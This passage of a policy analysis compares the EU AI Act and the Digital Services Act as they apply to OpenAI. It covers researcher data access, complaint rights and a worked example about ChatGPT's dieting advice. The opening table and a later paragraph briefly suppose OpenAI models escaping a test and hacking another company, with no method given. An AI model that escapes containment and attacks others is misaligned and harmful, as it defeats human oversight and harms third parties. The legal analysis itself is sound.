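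| What goes wrong | AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models escape from a test and hack another company | OpenAI may have failed to assess and reduce systemic risk | Does not apply, because the ChatGPT service played no part |
| ChatGPT searches the web and gives many voters the wrong polling date | Matters only if it points to a systemic risk in the model | OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to elections |
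| A small company's chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, encourages self-harm | OpenAI has duties for the model, the small company very few | The strictest duties do not apply below 45 million users |

In remarks to Politico in late 2025, relayed by PYMNTS, Vermeulen contrasted voluntary AI safety frameworks with the DSA's binding duties. That contrast is weaker now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for model providers.

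The overlap could also give OpenAI a defence. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a model is embedded in a very large platform or search engine that is subject to the DSA's risk rules, regulators should presume the corresponding AI Act duties fulfilled unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI could cite this if the AI Office questioned its assessment of a risk to elections. The presumption would help much less in the Hugging Face case, since the DSA was not written to deal with models that break out of tests.

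The Commission enforces both laws against OpenAI through teams in the same department, so the teams should find it fairly easy to coordinate. They will need to, because EU law restricts punishing a company twice for the same conduct. The DSA would probably be the better choice for misleading answers about an election, because its maximum fine is twice as high and the Commission would not have to trace the fault to the model.

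## What researchers and civil society can obtain

Researchers and civil society groups can help to enforce the DSA and the AI Act if they have access (the right to obtain a company's data or test its system) or standing (the right to bring a complaint and have an authority deal with it). A university team with only access can publish its findings, but no regulator has to respond. If an NGO has only standing, it can complain, but it has to rely on evidence it can gather from outside the company.

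The DSA gives researchers a right of access, which Vermeulen argued for before the law existed. The AI Act gives them no such right, and its complaint rights are weaker than those in the GDPR and the DSA.

### Vermeulen's case for a duty to share data

Before the DSA, researchers could study only what platforms chose to share. In *The Keys to the Kingdom*, Vermeulen gives the example of Social Science One, a partnership between Facebook and academics. In July 2018 it promised about a petabyte of data on the links Facebook users had clicked, but in September 2019 it released 7 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of one per cent of that. Facebook said the GDPR and a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing data on individual users.

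Vermeulen argued that the GDPR allowed platforms to share personal data, but that the available legal grounds were poorly suited to research. A platform could ask its users for consent, but they can withdraw it at any time, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could also rely on a "legitimate interest" in the research. It would then have to weigh each project's aims and methods against users' rights, which would let it reject projects it disliked.

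Vermeulen preferred a legal obligation as the ground for sharing data. If a law orders a platform to give data to an approved researcher, the platform does not need its users' consent and does not get to judge the research. A legal duty also addresses platforms' lack of incentive to volunteer data that could lead to criticism or new regulation. Vermeulen first recommended such a duty in a draft of November 2020. The Commission included one in its DSA proposal a month later, and it became Article 40.

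The Commission later took the same view in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules for Article 40. It confirmed that the article creates a legal obligation in the GDPR's sense, so a platform can no longer refuse an approved request by arguing that it has no legal ground to share the data.

Vermeulen criticised the proposal for covering only academics. The final law is somewhat broader, because an NGO can qualify if scientific research is its main goal. He also wanted platforms and researchers to agree on a GDPR code of conduct, which would define who counts as a researcher and what safeguards they need. An independent body would monitor the code and could provide a secure place to analyse the data.

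### Company forms and the draft rules

Under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its service, such as posts. To get non-public data, such as the results of internal experiments, they have to apply through a Digital Services Coordinator under Article 40(4).

The route for public data opened in 2023. Vermeulen and an institute at George Washington University examined how platforms were handling it in a report that the Commission published in April 2024. Correia de Carvalho (2024) reports in *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* that most platforms required researchers to fill in an application form. Google accepted only researchers based in the EU, although the DSA sets no such limit. TikTok asked for a summary of their literature review. YouTube, TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn required a copy of the research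 before publication, which Correia de Carvalho thought could put pressure on researchers.

The Commission published draft rules on researchers' access to non-public data in October 2024. Vermeulen analysed them the same day in *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*. Each platform would have to provide a "data inventory" that lists examples of its data sets and suggests ways to access them. He expected the inventory to remove a common obstacle, since researchers can't easily ask for data they don't know exists. They could still ask for data outside the inventory.

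A common portal would handle applications from every member state. It would also publish an overview of each request that a coordinator had approved and sent to a platform, so later applicants could see which requests had succeeded. A platform that disagreed with a request could ask for mediation at its own expense.

Researchers outside the EU could also apply, provided they studied systemic risks within the EU. If personal data would be transferred to them, the coordinator would have to consult a data protection authority unless the EU had recognised the other country's privacy protection as adequate. Vermeulen counted the United States among the recognised countries. That was too optimistic, because the EU's decision on the US covers only organisations that join a certification scheme, and most American universities probably cannot join.

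Vermeulen noted that the draft left much of the vetting to the national coordinators, who would have to decide how much data protection is enough and what "independent from commercial interests" means.

### The final rules and the first applications

The Commission adopted the final rules in July 2025. It renamed the inventories "catalogues" and still does not require them to be complete. Coordinators may consult data protection authorities about transfers abroad but no longer have to. Mediation cannot bind the coordinator, who still decides whether to change the request.

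The final rules also give coordinators more time. Van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that they have 80 working days to turn an application into a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, the coordinator has another 15 to decide on them, and mediation can add 40 working days. By his count, the process can take 150 working days, or about seven months, and coordinators can extend their part of it. A researcher on a short contract could receive the data after the funding has run out.

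Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, submitted the application through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria.

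In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the mistakes they made in their application. They failed to prove their university affiliation because their documents were in a language the Irish authority does not accept. They also fell short on independence from commercial interests and on data security, two criteria that the rules leave largely to coordinators. They had prepared the application like a research grant, and concluded that it needed a university's lawyers and security staff from the start. The Dutch coordinator's assessment was only an opinion, because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland and Irish law governed the decision.

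Coordinators had received 49 applications for access to non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). By mid-September, almost eleven months after the portal opened, coordinators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

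Researchers have had more success with public data, though results vary widely by platform. Bruns, reporting on another talk, writes that TikTok approved about three quarters of the applications it received, while X rejected about three quarters. In May 2024, X accepted 4.7% of applications.

The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing access to public data. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that X had only three employees assessing applications, all part-time. The Commission decided that X may not charge researchers for this data, or reject them for living outside the EU or lacking an affiliation. It also objected to X's contractual ban on scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). An NGO that cannot get non-public data may therefore still be able to collect public posts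 itself.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms argue that their data is too sensitive to give to researchers, who might handle it carelessly. The worry has some basis, since Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an app built by a University of Cambridge academic. But Weller pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell data, which makes their concern less convincing, at least for the data they sell.

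Under Article 40(5), a platform can ask the coordinator to change a request if access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. Vermeulen thought this exception was too broad when the Commission proposed it in 2020. Auditors see the same kind of material and must keep it confidential, so he argued that platforms should not be able to refuse researchers who meet the same standard. The final rules partly match his position. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions, such as making researchers work inside a secure system, but they do not automatically justify a refusal.

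Platforms still know far more than the coordinators about what data they hold. Van de Kerkhof notes that if a platform objects to a request for data that its catalogue does not list, neither the coordinator nor the researcher is likely to be able to verify the objection. He also sees a privacy risk, because a university under political pressure, in Russia or even in the US, might have to share Europeans' data with its government, and coordinators have no clear power to reject its request for that reason.

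Privacy is a stronger objection to giving researchers data from chatbots than from social networks. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing a name from a long conversation may not hide who wrote it. A secure system from which researchers can take only statistics would address most of the privacy problem, but it would make it harder for other scientists to check the results.

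### What the AI Act offers outsiders

Outsiders can use or influence six of the AI Act's provisions, and most of them leave the authority free to do nothing.

| Provision | Who can use it | What the authority has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85, complaints | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | Take the complaint into account under its own procedures; no duty to give a decision |
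| Article 87, whistleblowing | People who learn of a breach through their work | National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months |
| Article 89, complaints about models | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | No stated duty to reply |
| Article 90, alerts | The scientific panel | The Commission may investigate but does not have to |
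| Article 67, advisory forum | Members the Commission appoints from industry, civil society and academia | No duty to follow the forum's advice |
| Article 77, fundamental rights | Public bodies such as equality authorities | If documents on a high-risk system are not enough, the market surveillance authority must organise a test |

The right to complain under Article 85 is open to the most people, since a complainant does not have to be a victim or even a user. But the article refers to market surveillance authorities, so it does not clearly cover breaches by model providers. A complaint about ChatGPT itself presumably goes to the AI Office, whose powers over such systems date from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

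Article 89 gives only "downstream" companies, such as a start-up that builds a tutoring app on an OpenAI model, a formal right to complain that the model's provider has broken its duties. A university that finds a dangerous flaw in the same model has no such right, but it can write to the AI Office or brief a member of the scientific panel, which can send an alert or ask the Commission to demand information from the provider.

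Whistleblowers have the best chance of getting an answer. Under Article 87, the EU's general whistleblowing law protects employees, contractors and job applicants from retaliation, and the AI Office has had its own reporting channel since November 2025. The law does not cover outside researchers who find the same problems by testing a model.

Article 77 helps civil society only indirectly. A group that suspects a recruitment program of discriminating can take its evidence to an equality body, which under the 2024 text can demand the program's documentation. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted such bodies to request it through the market surveillance authority. Either way, the documents go to the public body, not the group. The provision also covers only high-risk uses, so it will have little effect before December 2027.

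In November 2021, while legislators were drafting the Act, more than 100 civil society groups led by the network European Digital Rights called for a right to redress and for public interest organisations to be able to complain. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 would have made authorities tell complainants the outcome and let people challenge the authority in court. Legislators dropped both provisions from the final Act. Restoring them would probably help outsiders more than another seat on the advisory forum, which advises only when the Commission or the member states' AI board asks it to.

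### Complaints under the GDPR and the DSA

The GDPR gives complainants the strongest position. The data protection authority must investigate as far as appropriate and tell the complainant the result. If the authority ignores a complaint or doesn't update the complainant within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court. People can also authorise a non-profit to act for them, and some countries let non-profits complain without anyone's authorisation.

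A GDPR complaint has to be about someone's personal data. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator that ChatGPT had falsely said a man had murdered his children. The GDPR suits that case because it requires personal data to be accurate. It does not help someone who received bad medical advice that contained no false information about them.

Under the DSA, users can complain to the coordinator in their own country, or authorise a non-profit to do so. The coordinator must assess the complaint and, where appropriate, forward it to the coordinator where the company is established. Both sides have a right to be heard and to learn how the case is progressing, but the DSA sets no deadline for a decision. Companies can also contest how coordinators handle complaints. X did so in Ireland's High Court, arguing that Coimisiún na Meán was exceeding its powers, and lost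 in October 2026 (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026).

### An example: ChatGPT and dieting advice

Suppose a Belgian university team and a Belgian children's charity suspect that ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. Both can ask it questions and record the answers. Doing this thousands of times would require software, but OpenAI's terms prohibit extracting ChatGPT's answers automatically. The Commission's decision against X may not help, because it concerned public posts and ChatGPT shows each answer to one person. The team could pay to test the underlying model through OpenAI's API, but the model may behave differently there than in ChatGPT.

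From January 2027, when the DSA's strictest duties start to apply to ChatGPT, the team can also request non-public data. It might ask how many conversations OpenAI's filters flagged for eating disorders, and what OpenAI found when it tested warnings. The team can apply through the Belgian coordinator, but Coimisiún na Meán would decide because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. Coimisiún na Meán accepts documents only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

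If the team applied at the start of February, it could expect a decision around the end of May. If OpenAI contested the request, the team could expect the data around September. OpenAI might also argue that its designation covers only web search and that most of these conversations fall outside it.

The charity probably could not get this data itself, because research is not its main goal. It can complain under the DSA, either in its own name, if it uses ChatGPT, or on behalf of a teenager who authorises it to do so. But only the Commission can enforce the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the charity cannot force it to open a case.

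Researchers and civil society could eventually read OpenAI's risk assessment. Very large services have to publish their risk assessments and audits, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a free, searchable library of them. The first designated platforms published their risk assessments about nineteen months after designation. On that schedule, OpenAI's would appear in spring 2028.

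The AI Act would help them less. The charity can file an Article 85 complaint, but it must identify a rule that ChatGPT broke, and few of the Act's rules apply to an ordinary chatbot. The closest fit is the ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including their age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Bad advice alone probably does not meet that test. If the charity built its own helpline chatbot on an OpenAI model, it would apparently count as a downstream company and could complain about the model under Article 89.

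The university team could apply for free testing access under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories promise to give some outside evaluators access to their most capable models and not to retaliate over findings made in good faith. But OpenAI chooses the evaluators, and the tests concern systemic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a project on dieting advice would have a weak claim to access.

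Neither law lets the team or the charity inspect the model's weights, see the Commission's case file or demand a decision by a fixed date. They can ask for documents under the EU's general transparency law, but the Commission can refuse to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests. If the charity has official status as a consumer representative, it can sue OpenAI in a national court for breaches of either law that harm consumers, though it would still need evidence.

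The quickest way to get real conversations may be to ask teenagers for them. The GDPR gives users a right to a copy of their data, and ChatGPT lets them export their chats, which they could give to the university team. The teenagers who volunteer may not be typical, which is the weakness Vermeulen saw in relying on consent.
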